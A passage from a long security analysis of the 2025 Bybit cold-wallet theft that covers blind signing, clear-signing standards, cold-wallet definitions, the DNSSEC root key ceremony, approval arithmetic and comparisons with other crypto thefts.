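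This is blind signing, and the industry already knew about it. Three months before the theft, Ledger's Charles Guillemet gave a conference talk, *DeFi Can't Move Forward Without Clear Signing* (2024), whose abstract describes blind signing as the default in decentralised finance and "an existential threat". In a very similar theft in October 2024, attackers took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service that also used Safe. CertiK reports that they put malware on several Radiant developers' computers, so that Safe's page displayed a legitimate transaction while the hardware wallets received a malicious one. At Bybit, attackers got the same result by compromising the supplier instead of the victim's own machines.

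### Could the signers have noticed?

The published accounts don't establish exactly what the Ledger displayed. Ethereum's EIP-712 standard covers messages with named fields, and a device that supports it can show the recipient, amount, data and operation type one after another. Other devices show only a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of the whole message that a person can't interpret. Zhou's "block of code" could describe either a hash or a long, unreadable data field.

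If the devices showed only a hash, the signers could not have spotted the attack by reading the screen more carefully, because the hash of the attackers' transaction would have looked just as random as the hash of the real one.

If the devices showed named fields, the signers could have seen that the recipient was not the hot wallet, the operation type was 1 instead of 0, and the data field was filled when it should have been empty. The plainest clue was the amount, which would have appeared as zero instead of thousands of ether. Rivas and colleagues agree that carefully checking the data and the operation type could have prevented the theft.

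They also give two reasons why a signer might have looked and still approved. On 14 January, five weeks earlier, Bybit had moved some of its mETH tokens with a similar but legitimate delegate call. A signer who remembered it would not have found a 1 in the operation field alarming. The zero ether amount may not have seemed strange either, since a token transfer normally sends no ether and puts the number of tokens in the data field.

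The other reason is that EIP-712 decodes only the outer message. The data field contained a second instruction, addressed to another contract, and the device could not determine what that contract would do with it. Rivas and colleagues compared the original and altered requests in MetaMask, a popular browser wallet, and showed the message on a Trezor Model T hardware wallet. They concluded that a user could easily mistake one request for the other. *Implement EIP-7730 today*, by Trail of Bits, a security firm that audits smart contracts, agrees and adds that most users would find the technical details nearly impossible to detect.

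The precedent of 14 January is weaker than it seems, because the signers meant to move tokens that day, whereas on 21 February they meant to move plain ether, which needs no data and no delegate call. Bybit's failure was mostly procedural. A written checklist with the hot wallet's address, the expected amount and an operation type of 0 would have exposed the swap on any device that displayed those fields, even to signers who did not understand delegate calls. But it is unrealistic to expect an executive without a checklist to notice the swap at ten in the evening, during a routine transfer, with a correct-looking page open beside the device.

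### Comparing hashes on a second machine

A signer whose device shows only a hash can still check a transaction by calculating the hash of the intended transfer on a separate computer and comparing it with the one on the device. Any change to the transaction changes the hash, so on 21 February the two would not have matched. Trail of Bits names the lack of a check on a separate device as one of the immediate causes of the theft, and Michael Lewellen of the security firm Blockaid told DL News that signers should verify sensitive transactions independently of the web page.

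Trail of Bits divides the full check into three parts. The signer reads the transaction on the main computer, confirms that its hash matches the one on the hardware wallet, and then uses a second computer to confirm that the hash and the decoded instructions match the intended action. Comparing the hashes on the main computer and the wallet is not enough by itself, because an altered page could show the malicious transaction's hash beside the harmless transaction's description.

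The second computer also needs information from a trustworthy source. If the signer copies the transaction data from the altered page, both machines may show the same wrong transaction. Typing in the intended recipient and amount from the company's own records is safer. The same problem affects simulation, in which a program predicts the outcome of a transaction before anyone signs it. CertiK recommends simulation but reports that it revealed nothing at Radiant, probably because the signers simulated the transaction that the page displayed.

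Trail of Bits considers the three-part check unrealistic for ordinary users because it takes several minutes per transaction. That objection hardly applies to Bybit, which made these transfers every two or three weeks and moved tens of millions of dollars each time.

Rivas and colleagues note that signatures on Safe's server are effectively public, and they suggest an internal service that checks each pending transaction against the company's rules. If their reconstruction is right, the first signature on 21 February did not match the transfer stored with it, so a service that checked signatures as they arrived could have raised an alarm before the second executive signed.

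### Making the device readable

The more ambitious remedy is clear signing, in which hardware wallets display transactions in plain language. The main standard is EIP-7730, also written ERC-7730. A contract's developers write a short description file that specifies what each instruction does and how a wallet should display its inputs. In Trail of Bits' example, a list of long numbers becomes an offer to swap 0.5 ether for at least 800 USDC, a dollar-backed token, valid until a given date. The device produces this text from the same data it is about to sign, so if an altered web page changes the data, the displayed text changes too.

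Before this standard, Ledger relied on separate apps that developers wrote for its devices. Those apps are expensive to build and maintain, while a description file takes a few hours to write. Trail of Bits counted fewer than 200 of the apps in June 2025, and many were simple wallets.

Ledger started the project in 2023 and, by its own account, handed it to the Ethereum Foundation on 12 May 2026 so that no single vendor would control it. The Ethereum Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, credits contributions from other wallet makers, including Trezor and MetaMask. Ledger's *The Evolution of Clear Signing* (2026) describes a second version of the standard, which added support for transactions that span several blockchains.

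Adoption by late 2026 is hard to measure. Ledger lists three of its products that already use clear signing, including its multisignature service for companies. But Coin Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Launches “Clear Signing” Standard to Replace Unreadable Transaction Approvals* notes that nobody has set a mandatory timeline. Nobody seems to have published figures since the launch on how many contracts have descriptions, either. WalletConnect, a company that connects wallets to websites and took part in the work, said the foundation had removed "every structural barrier" to adoption, but developers still have to write the descriptions and wallets still have to use them.

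Clear signing might not have stopped the Bybit theft, despite what the announcements suggest. A description of Safe's own contract could have made the outer message readable, so that the device showed a delegate call to an unfamiliar contract. The inner instruction would have been harder to make readable, because the attackers had written that unfamiliar contract and were unlikely to supply an honest description of it. A wallet that finds no description can refuse to sign, which is safe but blocks every contract that nobody has described yet. It can also show the raw data instead, but then the signer is blind signing again. As long as many contracts lack descriptions, users will often see raw data and get used to approving it.

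Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reports that anyone can add a description to the public registry, so an attacker could also submit a false one. Independent reviewers vouch for the accuracy of descriptions, and each wallet's developer decides which reviewers to trust. This arrangement is reasonable, but a careless reviewer or developer could let a misleading description reach users who have learned to believe what the screen shows.

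### What people do with a readable request

Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, tested whether plain-language explanations change what people approve. They first surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. In a signing request, 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient, but few looked at technical fields. When asked what they trusted, 64% named a familiar interface or brand, and only 32% relied on contract data they could verify. Bybit's signers saw the right amount and recipient in a familiar interface from a well-known brand.

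Qin and Duan showed 30 people eight simulated requests. The participants agreed to sign a request from a suspicious contract 43.3% of the time, as often as they agreed to an ordinary request to spend tokens. They signed a phishing request 40% of the time.

For the main experiment, Qin and Duan recruited 128 people who had used cryptocurrency wallets and assigned them at random to one of two interfaces. One imitated MetaMask's normal signing screen, and the other added a plain-language summary of the request and a colour-coded risk label. Each participant judged six requests, two at each of three levels of risk.

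| Request (risk level) | Signed with the normal screen | Signed with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log in to a marketplace (low) | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible (low) | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an organisation (medium) | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move tokens between blockchains (medium) | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Give unlimited access to tokens (high) | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request (high) | 32.7% | 17.7% |

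The explanations made people more willing to sign safe requests and less willing to sign dangerous ones. Overall accuracy rose from 67.9% to 84.2%. But many more people turned down a transfer between blockchains, which fell between the safe and dangerous requests in risk. Some participants complained that the interface labelled a request "medium" risk without telling them why.

The paper has some errors, so I would be cautious about its exact numbers. Qin and Duan report 64 people in each group, but the percentages in their table fit groups of 52 and 51, and one of their statistical tests also gives a total of 103. They write that both groups were more than 85% accurate on low-risk and medium-risk requests, but the signing rates contradict this. Their text and table also give different completion times. The drop in dangerous approvals is large enough that it probably holds despite these errors,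 but I would not rely on the overall accuracy figures.

The participants were mostly retail users with no real money at stake, so the rates don't apply directly to executives at an exchange. Still, about one person in six approved the phishing request even with a warning label next to it. The explanations also came from software on the user's computer. That might have been enough at Bybit, where investigators found no intrusion on the signers' machines, but malware like that used at Radiant could have altered the explanations too.

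### Tying the signature to the intention

Another approach is to have the signer state what should happen and a separate system refuse to sign anything else, so the signer no longer has to make the comparison. De Lachèze-Murel and Grilhault des Fontaines propose that a user send a plain request, such as a transfer from the cold wallet to the hot wallet, to a locked-down server, which would check it against fixed rules and build the transaction itself. A rule that the cold wallet may pay only the hot wallet would have blocked the attackers' transaction. But Dfns would also keep the signing keys on the provider's side, so anyone who took over the provider's systems could cause more damage than the attackers did through Safe.

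The Binance theft of October 2026 is an example of this risk. Syed and colleagues cite an early announcement in which Binance said it had found no evidence of leaked private keys. They therefore ask how an exchange could stop unauthorised withdrawals when an attacker controls a service allowed to request signatures. Binance has since described a months-long intrusion that began with a tampered developer download and a fake recruitment process, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Syed and colleagues don't claim their design would have prevented the theft.

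Their design gives the job to several separate systems, so that the service that builds a transaction cannot also approve it.

1. The customer confirms the recipient, amount, asset and network. An independent "intent authority" signs a record of this and sends it straight to the systems that guard the signing keys.
2. The exchange's ordinary service builds the transaction. A guarding system decodes the exact data awaiting signature and compares every effect with the record. If it finds a difference, or something it cannot interpret, it holds the transaction.
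3. The guarding system obtains fresh evidence that the machines involved are running approved software.
4. A separate database marks the record as used, so that nobody can use it twice, and charges the payment to a spending budget.
5. Only then do the signers release their signatures.

If B is the budget limit for a period and U is the amount already committed, the system admits a new payment x only when U + x ≤ B. It checks this before anyone signs, and it counts the payment as spent even if the transaction later seems to have failed.

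Changes to who controls a wallet or which program it runs need an approval process separate from the routine one, even when they move no money. Syed and colleagues note that the Bybit transaction was such a change. It would also have failed the comparison in the second step if the intent authority had recorded the transfer the executives saw.

That condition is the design's weak point. The attackers at Bybit let the executives enter the real transfer and swapped it later. Against this design, they would try to swap it earlier, so that the page displayed one transfer and sent another to the intent authority. To prevent that, the authority would have to show the customer the details on a display the page does not control, and "what you see is what you sign" would again depend on one screen. Syed and colleagues assume such a protected channel but have not built one.

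They built a small model of the rules and tested it with invented payment records. It rejected all 1,200 bad requests, which covered 12 kinds of manipulation, and accepted all 3,000 good ones. When they sent 64 requests of 20 units each at once against a budget of 100, it admitted exactly five in each of 20 trials. They also removed seven of the checks one at a time, and each time the attack that check was meant to stop got through. These tests show that the rules are consistent and that the program follows them. They provide little evidence of how the design would hold up against real attackers, because the model had no real blockchain transactions, no hardware evidence and no group of signers.

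The most useful test gave the attacker the intent authority's key, so that every false request looked genuine. The attacker submitted 100 payments of 9 units, each with a fee allowance of 1. With budgets of 100, 250 and 500 units, the attacker stole 90, 225 and 450. The budget limited the loss even though the comparison of intentions had failed completely.

A similar limit could have greatly reduced Bybit's loss, but only together with a rule that kept routine approvals from replacing the wallet's program. The executives meant to move 13,000 or 30,000 ether, about 3% or 7.5% of the ether they lost. Without a rule against replacing the program, a limit stored in it would have disappeared when the attackers replaced the program, and a limit enforced elsewhere would no longer have applied, because the new program needed no signatures.

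## Whether the wallet was offline

Bybit said the emptied wallet was a cold wallet. On the day of the theft, McGrath (2025), in *Bybit just suffered the biggest attack in crypto history*, called it one of the exchange's offline wallets, and *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026), an academic analysis of the theft, still refers to Bybit's "cold-wallet infrastructure". But de Lachèze-Murel and Grilhault des Fontaines put "cold wallet" in quotation marks, because they take the term to imply a fully offline setup, which Safe and a Ledger device don't provide. These writers agree on how Bybit's wallet worked but disagree about what has to be offline for a wallet to count as cold.

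### Two definitions

On the usual definition, a wallet is cold if its signing key never touches a networked computer. This is key isolation.

Distrust has a stricter standard. It calls a system cold only if people can build, operate and verify every component offline. By that standard, a system is hot if any part depends on trusting a networked component, even if its maker calls it cold. This standard, "full isolation" for short, covers the whole signing process: the program that prepares a transaction, the screen on which people check it and the device that signs it.

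Bybit's wallet had key isolation, since the three keys stayed inside Ledger devices and the attackers never obtained them. It did not have full isolation, because the signers' browsers loaded the signing interface from Safe's cloud storage. That page prepared the transaction and gave the only easily readable description of it. The signers probably also used ordinary computers. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* calls them "general-purpose workstations", though it notes that this is an inference from outside.

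### A thief needs a signature, not a key

A thief can get a valid signature on his own message by stealing the key, or by getting the message to the owner's hardware wallet and having the owner sign it. Keeping the key offline blocks only the theft of the key, because the wallet must still accept messages to make payments. Distrust calls it a common misconception that an offline key is enough to make a system secure.

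Key isolation still makes a thief's work harder. A thief who has stolen the keys can sign as often as he likes, at any time. The Bybit attackers had to wait almost two days for the executives to make a transfer, and then deceive all three. But they needed only one signed message. Even a wallet that can only make payments can lose its whole balance to one message that pays everything to the thief.

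Hot wallets have the same weakness, often with no person required to approve the payment. *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody* (2026) describes an attacker who controls an exchange's withdrawal system and sends a well-formed but unauthorised payment to an honest signing machine. According to Binance's preliminary account of its October 2026 theft, the attackers similarly reached its signing systems from outside the normal withdrawal process, and 18,270 bitcoin left a hot wallet.

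### Four arrangements

The two definitions classify some wallets differently. The last column of this table applies when an attacker has taken over the online computer or web page that prepares transactions.

| Arrangement | Key isolation | Full isolation | What the attacker gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key on paper in a safe | Yes | Depends on how the owner signs | Nothing until someone uses the key |
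| Hardware wallet plugged into an online laptop | Yes | Not if the signer relies on the laptop's screen | A signature on a false transaction |
| Offline machine that receives transactions by QR code but cannot decode them | Yes | No | A signature on a false transaction |
| Offline machine that decodes and checks transactions | Yes | Yes, if its own software is sound | A refusal, if the check covers everything that matters |

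A key on paper can't sign a transaction, so the owner has to enter it into a machine to spend the money. The wallet is then only as cold as that machine. If the machine is an ordinary laptop, the wallet fails both definitions the first time anyone uses it. Keeping a key on paper works well for money that nobody needs to move, but an exchange has to move money to refill its hot wallet.

Bybit used a hardware wallet connected to an online laptop. That connection matters less than whether the wallet has its own display. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) argues that such a display lets a user detect a tampered computer by comparing the details the wallet shows with the intended transaction before confirming. Without one, the attacker could show harmless details everywhere the user looks. The argument doesn't hold for blind signing, in which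 the user has to rely on the laptop for the transaction details.

The QR-code machine has no cable or network connection, which makes it harder to infect with malware than Bybit's setup. But the altered file in Safe's storage would have worked against it almost unchanged, because a QR code can carry a false transaction, and an owner whose machine can't decode the transaction has to trust the online screen.

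An offline machine that decodes transactions would have shown Bybit's executives the delegate call. Better still, it could have stored the hot wallet's address in its own memory and signed payments only to that address.

Delegate calls are hard to check even on this machine, because the code they run is on the blockchain, which the machine can't access while offline. Trail of Bits warns that delegate calls can change the meaning of what an offline signer approves. It recommends turning them off, or designing the wallet contract so that a signature is valid only for one specific piece of code. Full isolation therefore requires transactions simple enough to check using only information available offline.

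### The root key ceremony

The internet's naming system has kept its top signing key fully isolated, or nearly so, since 2010. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain, with the root key signing key at the top. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, holds this key through its IANA function. Verisign, an American company, holds a lesser key and uses it to sign the root's everyday data. ICANN regularly uses the root key only to sign Verisign's keys, once a quarter.

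It does this at a ceremony, which Duane Wessels of Verisign describes in *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023).

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file with the keys it wants signed and sends it to IANA over the internet.
2. On the day, staff open two safes. They take out a laptop with no network connection, a DVD with its operating system, and the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds the root key.
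3. Key holders from outside the organisation activate the module with smart cards. It takes three of the seven.
4. Staff bring in Verisign's file on a USB drive. The signing program decodes the file, checks it, and displays the identifiers of the keys and the dates for which each signature would be valid.
5. The program also computes a hash of the file and displays it as 32 words, beginning "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur" at one ceremony in 2022.
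6. A Verisign representative, whose identity and employment the staff have checked, reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent. Everyone else compares them with the screen.
7. If the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign.

The USB drive, like the QR code, would carry a false file as easily as a true one. The spoken words guard against this, because an intruder who swapped the file on IANA's server would also have to change the list in the representative's hands. The Root Zone KSK Operator (2025), the ICANN affiliate that runs the ceremony, requires this comparison through a separate channel in its practice statement.

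Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025), the signing program also checks each request against a written policy and the output of the previous ceremony. For example, it rejects a request for signatures that would be valid too far in the future. IANA publishes the program's source code, and outside experts review its critical parts.

The rules also limit what a successful deception could achieve. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) allows the root key to sign only one kind of record, the list of the root's own keys. Bybit's keys could authorise anything the wallet could do, including replacing its own program. The IANA policy also sets one PIN for all the smart cards and states it publicly, so the protection comes from the cards, the safes and the people watching.

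### What a ceremony costs

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) lists at least nine people for a signing: an administrator, two internal witnesses, two people who each know the combination of one safe, three of the outside key holders and a system administrator. Verisign's representative and the auditors are additional. The procedure's minimum numbers for IANA's two sites add up to 35 posts. Some participants travel a long way. One who goes to the site in Culpeper, Virginia, wrote *Signing the root in public* (2025), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses.

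The latest ceremony took place there on 12 November 2026. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), the organisers scheduled it from 1 p.m. to 5:30 p.m. and kept the next day free in case something went wrong. The names of the published log files suggest that the signing program started four times within 15 minutes, and that most of the afternoon was spent taking things out of safes, checking them and putting them back.

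Nine people working four and a half hours each put in about 40 hours. Bybit refilled its hot wallet every two or three weeks, or 17 to 26 times a year. A ceremony of this size for every refill would have taken 700 to 1,050 hours a year, about a third to a half of one full-time job, not counting travel and preparation. That is very little to protect $1.5 billion, and Bybit could have managed with fewer people.

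Delay is a better reason for an exchange to resist an air gap. NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* calls the air gap around a signing key a "conundrum" because every new batch of signatures needs another ceremony. IANA can accept this because it knows months ahead what it will have to sign, and one ceremony produces enough signatures for a whole quarter. Its policy requires only that it be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice.

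An exchange's customers can ask for their money at any time. McGrath reported that when news of the theft broke, Bybit's customers made what Zhou called "massive withdrawals". If the hot wallet runs out of funds while the key holders are on a plane, customers may conclude that the exchange is bankrupt. Bybit's executives could approve a transfer from wherever they were.

A slower signing ceremony can protect the cold wallet, but it also requires a larger hot wallet. If withdrawals exceed deposits by up to w a day and a refill takes t days, the hot wallet has to hold at least w × t. If refills take a week instead of a day, the exchange has to keep seven times as much money where an online attacker can reach it.

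Bybit could have avoided part of this by signing in advance, as IANA does. Its executives could have met once a quarter, used an offline machine to check a dozen fixed-size transfers to the hot wallet, and signed them all. Staff would then have released one whenever the hot wallet's balance fell. A thief with the signed transfers could only have moved money to Bybit's own hot wallet, though he could then have stolen it if he also controlled that wallet. Unusual transfers and a run on the exchange would still have required an emergency meeting.

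### Whether any wallet would count as cold

One objection to Distrust's definition is that hardly any wallet in use would count as cold. The software on an offline laptop came from the internet at some point, as did the address it is about to pay. Even the root ceremony depends on networked machines. Verisign sends its file to IANA online, and if an intruder altered the file inside Verisign before anyone computed the hash, the words read aloud to check the hash would match the altered file. If almost everything is hot, the term no longer captures the important difference between a key in a Ledger device and a key on a web server. Distrust also designs offline systems commercially, so it benefits from a definition that most of its competitors don't meet.

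Much of this objection is about contact with a network, but Distrust classifies a system as hot if it requires trust in a networked component. Data that came over a network doesn't require trust if the offline side can check it. For example, an address that arrives by email is harmless if the signer compares it with one recorded when the company set up the wallet. Software from the internet is acceptable if several engineers have built it independently and got identical files. The possible intruder at Verisign is an exception, but the root ceremony limits the damage by checking against the previous ceremony and restricting what the key may sign.

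Wallets that come close to the strict definition also exist. Distrust reports that several major digital-asset companies use its offline operating system in production. In August 2025, Hong Kong's securities regulator tightened its rules for licensed exchanges after seeing weaknesses such as "compromised third-party wallet solutions" in thefts abroad. According to *New SFC Custody Requirements for VATPs*, a summary by the law firm Charltons, exchanges must generate and keep their keys on air-gapped devices and ensure that nobody can alter the destination of a customer's withdrawal before the exchange signs it.

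The regulator went further than Distrust on one point, writing that cold wallets "should not include smart contracts on public blockchains", according to CoinGeek's *Hong Kong clamps down on digital asset custody compliance*. This rules out every Safe wallet, even one whose signers use the offline laptops that Distrust proposed to Safe. The rule would have protected Bybit's ether from the delegate call. But an exchange that follows it can't use a multisignature contract and has to require approval from several people another way, such as by splitting one key among several devices. Those devices can also sign a false payment if nobody checks it offline, so the ban doesn't replace full isolation.

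The strict definition is better for promises to customers, who probably take "offline" to mean that nobody can steal their money over the internet. An exchange's security staff would find either label less useful than a list of every networked machine whose compromise could change what the keys sign. Bybit's list would have included the three signers' computers, Safe's cloud storage and the laptop of any Safe developer who could access that storage.

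## Why three approvals did not amount to three checks

Two approval rules failed in the Bybit theft. Safe required colleagues to review any change before it reached customers, yet the altered file went live without a second person's approval. Bybit required three signatures on a transfer, and the attackers obtained all three from the authorized signers, who used the correct keys.

The attackers bypassed the approval rule at Safe by taking a route that required nobody's approval. At Bybit, they deceived the executives into approving a transaction that was different from the transfer shown on their screens.

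These failures need different remedies. More reviewers, or more careful ones, would not have helped Safe, because the attackers bypassed review through a direct route into its storage. Safe needed to close that route. At Bybit, the false transaction went through the normal approval process, so the executives needed information that the attackers didn't control, or a safeguard that could block a transaction even after three people had signed it.

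The attackers bypassed controls at Safe, which let them deceive Bybit's executives into signing one transaction. That transaction moved no money, but it gave the wallet a program that ignored signatures. The attackers then made five withdrawals that nobody at Bybit had approved.

### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Adding approvers makes sense if each of them is a separate chance to catch a fraud. If each of k approvers independently misses a fraudulent request with probability p, the chance that they all miss it is p^k. With three approvers who each miss one fraud in ten, one fraud in a thousand would get past all three.

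A common-cause failure, meaning one fault that defeats several safeguards at once, upsets this calculation. Let c be the probability that such a fault, for example an altered web page, fools every approver together. The rest of the time, with probability 1 − c, they make their mistakes separately. The chance that the fraud gets past all of them is then

c + (1 − c)p^k

The table uses p = 0.1 and c = 0.02. Both numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either of them at Bybit.

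| Approvers | Chance that a fraud passes, no shared fault | Chance with a 2% shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 2.0% |

Going from three approvers to six makes a successful fraud a thousand times less likely if there is no chance of a shared fault. If there is, adding approvers makes almost no difference, because the risk can't fall below c, the probability of that fault. If a fraud does get past three approvers in this example, the probability is about 95% that the shared fault was present. Halving c to 1% would lower the risk with three approvers to 1.1%, a much larger reduction than three more approvers would bring.

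The formula leaves out some things that make matters worse, such as the influence approvers have on one another even when no one has tampered with their screens. Zhou signed last, and a person who sees that two colleagues have already signed may look less closely.

Many wallets also accept signatures from any k members of a larger group, so an attacker can succeed with whichever members are easiest to fool. If each member independently has a 10% chance of missing a fraud, the chance that two particular members both miss it is 1%, but the chance that at least two out of five do is 8.1%. Adding signers helps when somebody loses a key, but it also makes deception easier unless k rises too.

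### What Bybit's signers had in common

The three executives had separate keys and computers, but they all used the same web page and Ledger devices, and they all expected a routine transfer. The page misled them, and the hard-to-read device screens and the routine made it unlikely that anyone would notice. One signer with a different setup could have stopped the theft. CertiK recommends command-line tools, which send typed instructions to the hardware wallet without a web page. If one executive had built the transfer that way, the attackers' transaction would have had two signatures and the real transfer one, and the wallet would have refused both.

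The signers' shared page also saved the attackers a great deal of work, because they could target all the signers by changing one file at a supplier. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits wrote in *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) that the attackers seemed to have compromised several signers' devices. That would have required breaking into at least three executives' computers and staying hidden on all of them.

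Bybit also had an AI system that scores transactions for risk and looks for unusual behaviour. This system was independent of the page, but it was probably monitoring the wrong stage. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems struggled here because the attackers targeted the approvals, before anything reached the blockchain. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* also lists a lack of real-time monitoring of the signing process among Bybit's weaknesses.

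### Where the fault lay in other thefts

Thieves in several other cases also got past a rule that required more than one key. They either deceived the key holders or took the keys, and what the key holders had in common varied.

| Theft | Loss | How the thieves got the signatures | What the approvers shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ronin, March 2022 | $615 million | Stole the keys | Key storage that a single line of attack could reach |
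| WazirX, July 2024 | $230 million | Deceived the signers | Probably infected computers |
| Radiant Capital, October 2024 | $50 million | Deceived the signers | The same malware on several computers |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | Deceived the signers | A supplier's web page |
| Drift, April 2026 | $285 million | Deceived two of five signers | Nothing that investigators have established |
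| Chainflip, November 2026 | $12.6 million | Stole shares of the keys | A networking library |

Ronin, a blockchain network built for the game Axie Infinity, is the clearest contrast with Bybit. Computers called validators had to sign withdrawals from Ronin's reserves, and the thieves took enough of the validators' keys to sign withdrawals themselves. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* attributes the theft to the way Ronin concentrated its keys, which let the thieves get all the keys they needed through one path of attack. This was a bypass because no person had to approve anything, so even a perfectly readable signing screen would have made no difference.

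Chainflip, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains, had spread its keys more widely, but an attacker still stole them. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, which retells the company's report, describes how the attacker registered as a validator by paying the minimum deposit. The attacker never joined the active group but could still open connections to its members. A flaw in a third-party networking library then let the attacker run code on the other validators' machines and copy their shares of the keys. The sum stolen was small compared with the other cases, but the theft is a clear example of a common-cause failure, because having many validators gave no protection against a flaw in software they all ran.

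At Radiant, the thieves posed as a trusted former contractor and sent malware in a zipped file over Telegram, according to CertiK. To make the approvals fail together, they had to infect several people's computers individually. Trail of Bits describes the theft from WazirX, an Indian exchange, as the same kind of attack. Its post said the same of Bybit before the forensic work showed otherwise, so its short account of WazirX needs some caution.

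A five-member Security Council controlled the most sensitive settings of Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana* (Garcia, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that an attacker had taken over the council's powers. *Drift Protocol Incident* (BlockSec, 2026) reconstructs the attack.

1. By 23 March, two council members had apparently signed transactions that the attacker had prepared. Solana signatures normally expire within minutes, but these transactions used a feature that keeps a signature valid until someone cancels it.
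2. On 27 March Drift changed the council's membership, which made the collected signatures useless. By 30 March the attacker had two valid ones again.
3. On 1 April, about a minute after Drift had made a test withdrawal of its own, the attacker submitted the signed transactions and became the platform's administrator.
4. The attacker made Drift accept a nearly worthless token as collateral, inflated its price and loosened the limits on withdrawals.
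5. Over about 12 minutes, the attacker made 31 withdrawals.

Any two of the five members could authorise such a change, and it took effect immediately. BlockSec wrote its account two days after the theft, using public records and Drift's first statement, and could say only that the attacker had used phishing or misleading requests. It reported no evidence that a single fault fooled both signers. Two separate mistakes were enough, and because the signatures didn't expire, the mistakes could happen days apart.

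Statistics on past thefts are a poor guide to how often signers are deceived. In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026) classified 218 incidents between January 2022 and March 2026, with losses of $7.76 billion. Stolen keys accounted for 45 incidents and $1.89 billion, and phishing and social engineering for 12 incidents and $1.51 billion. Bybit made up $1.44 billion of the phishing and social engineering losses, leaving about $70 million for the other eleven incidents. WazirX lost more than three times that, so Beyer must have classified it differently or left it out. Deceived signers may therefore account for more of the losses than Beyer's figures suggest.

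### Rules that do not depend on anyone's eyes

A rule that software applies to the transaction itself does not depend on what a web page displays. Bybit could have used several such rules, though some would have helped much more than others.

Turning off delegate calls, as Trail of Bits recommends, would have stopped the transaction of 21 February. But the attackers controlled what the executives signed, so they could have substituted another transaction, such as an ordinary payment of all the ether to themselves. Bybit would then have lost about $1.12 billion instead of $1.44 billion, because moving each kind of staked token would have required another signed transaction. The attackers might also have used the wallet's ordinary functions to replace its signers, then taken the tokens. Turning off delegate calls would have been slightly less convenient for Bybit, which had used one to move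 mETH in January.

A spending cap alone would not have stopped the theft, because the attackers' transaction moved zero ether. Binance lost its largest Ethereum hot wallet to a similar trick in October 2026. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that since May 2025 an ordinary Ethereum wallet has been able to sign a short note that gives a program control of it. The attackers submitted fifty such notes signed by Binance's wallet. Forty-nine failed because each note had to carry the wallet's current transaction number, which kept changing. The one that matched let them take 64 assets, worth about $2.5 billion, in a single transaction. A cap that counts only money leaving the wallet would have counted that note as zero.

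Attackers can also raise a cap before they start, as those who robbed Drift did. Dividing the money among several wallets limits losses without relying on a setting that someone could change. Unchained's *What Bybit and Safe Got Wrong* asks why $1.5 billion was in a single wallet. With ten wallets, the altered page could still have deceived Bybit's executives, but the attackers would have needed three new signatures for each wallet, and Bybit noticed the theft within about half an hour.

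A list of permitted recipients would have prevented the theft if the wallet had applied it to delegate calls as well as payments. An attacker could get around such a list by tricking the signers into adding an address, perhaps one described as the new hot wallet.

An attacker can also get around the recipient list by taking over an address already on it. *Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a theft from the hot and warm wallets of Bitget, the exchange that had lent ether to Bybit. Donnelly describes an account at Binance that accepted instructions from only one hot wallet. The thieves controlled that wallet, so they could move $780 million and then another $43 million out of the account without breaking its rule. With a recipient list, Bybit's loss would have depended on how well it guarded its hot wallet and how much it let accumulate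 there.

A time delay holds an approved instruction so that someone can cancel it before it takes effect. BlockSec argues that a delay at Drift would have given the company time to find and block the takeover. At Bybit, a delay would have worked only if someone had looked at the waiting transaction. If every transfer took a day, staff would not have been alarmed that the hot wallet was still empty after an hour. They would also have needed to check the queue somewhere other than Safe's page, which could have shown them the harmless transfer again.

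Delays also slow defenders. On the day of the theft, Bybit moved most of its remaining funds out of its Safe wallets. A one-day wait on every payment would have kept that money in wallets whose signing page Bybit could no longer trust. It is better to let payments to known addresses go through at once and delay everything else, including new recipients, new signers and new programs.

The people who watch the queue also need to know how to stop a transaction. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance noticed the first large transfers, worth almost $400 million, and began to investigate, but lost time because it had to work out on the spot how to revoke access. An attacker facing a delay would probably strike during a holiday, or steal the key that cancels transactions and use it to block the company's own transactions.

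### An automatic co-signer

An automatic co-signer is a program that holds one of the keys a wallet requires and signs only transactions that fit fixed rules. These rules can include all the limits above. A co-signer would not have signed the 21 February transaction if it had run on separate machines, decoded the actual transaction and allowed the cold wallet to pay only the hot wallet.

Because it doesn't use the signers' page, it also improves the arithmetic more than extra people do. If it misses a fraud with probability q, independently of the human approvers, the chance that the fraud succeeds becomes

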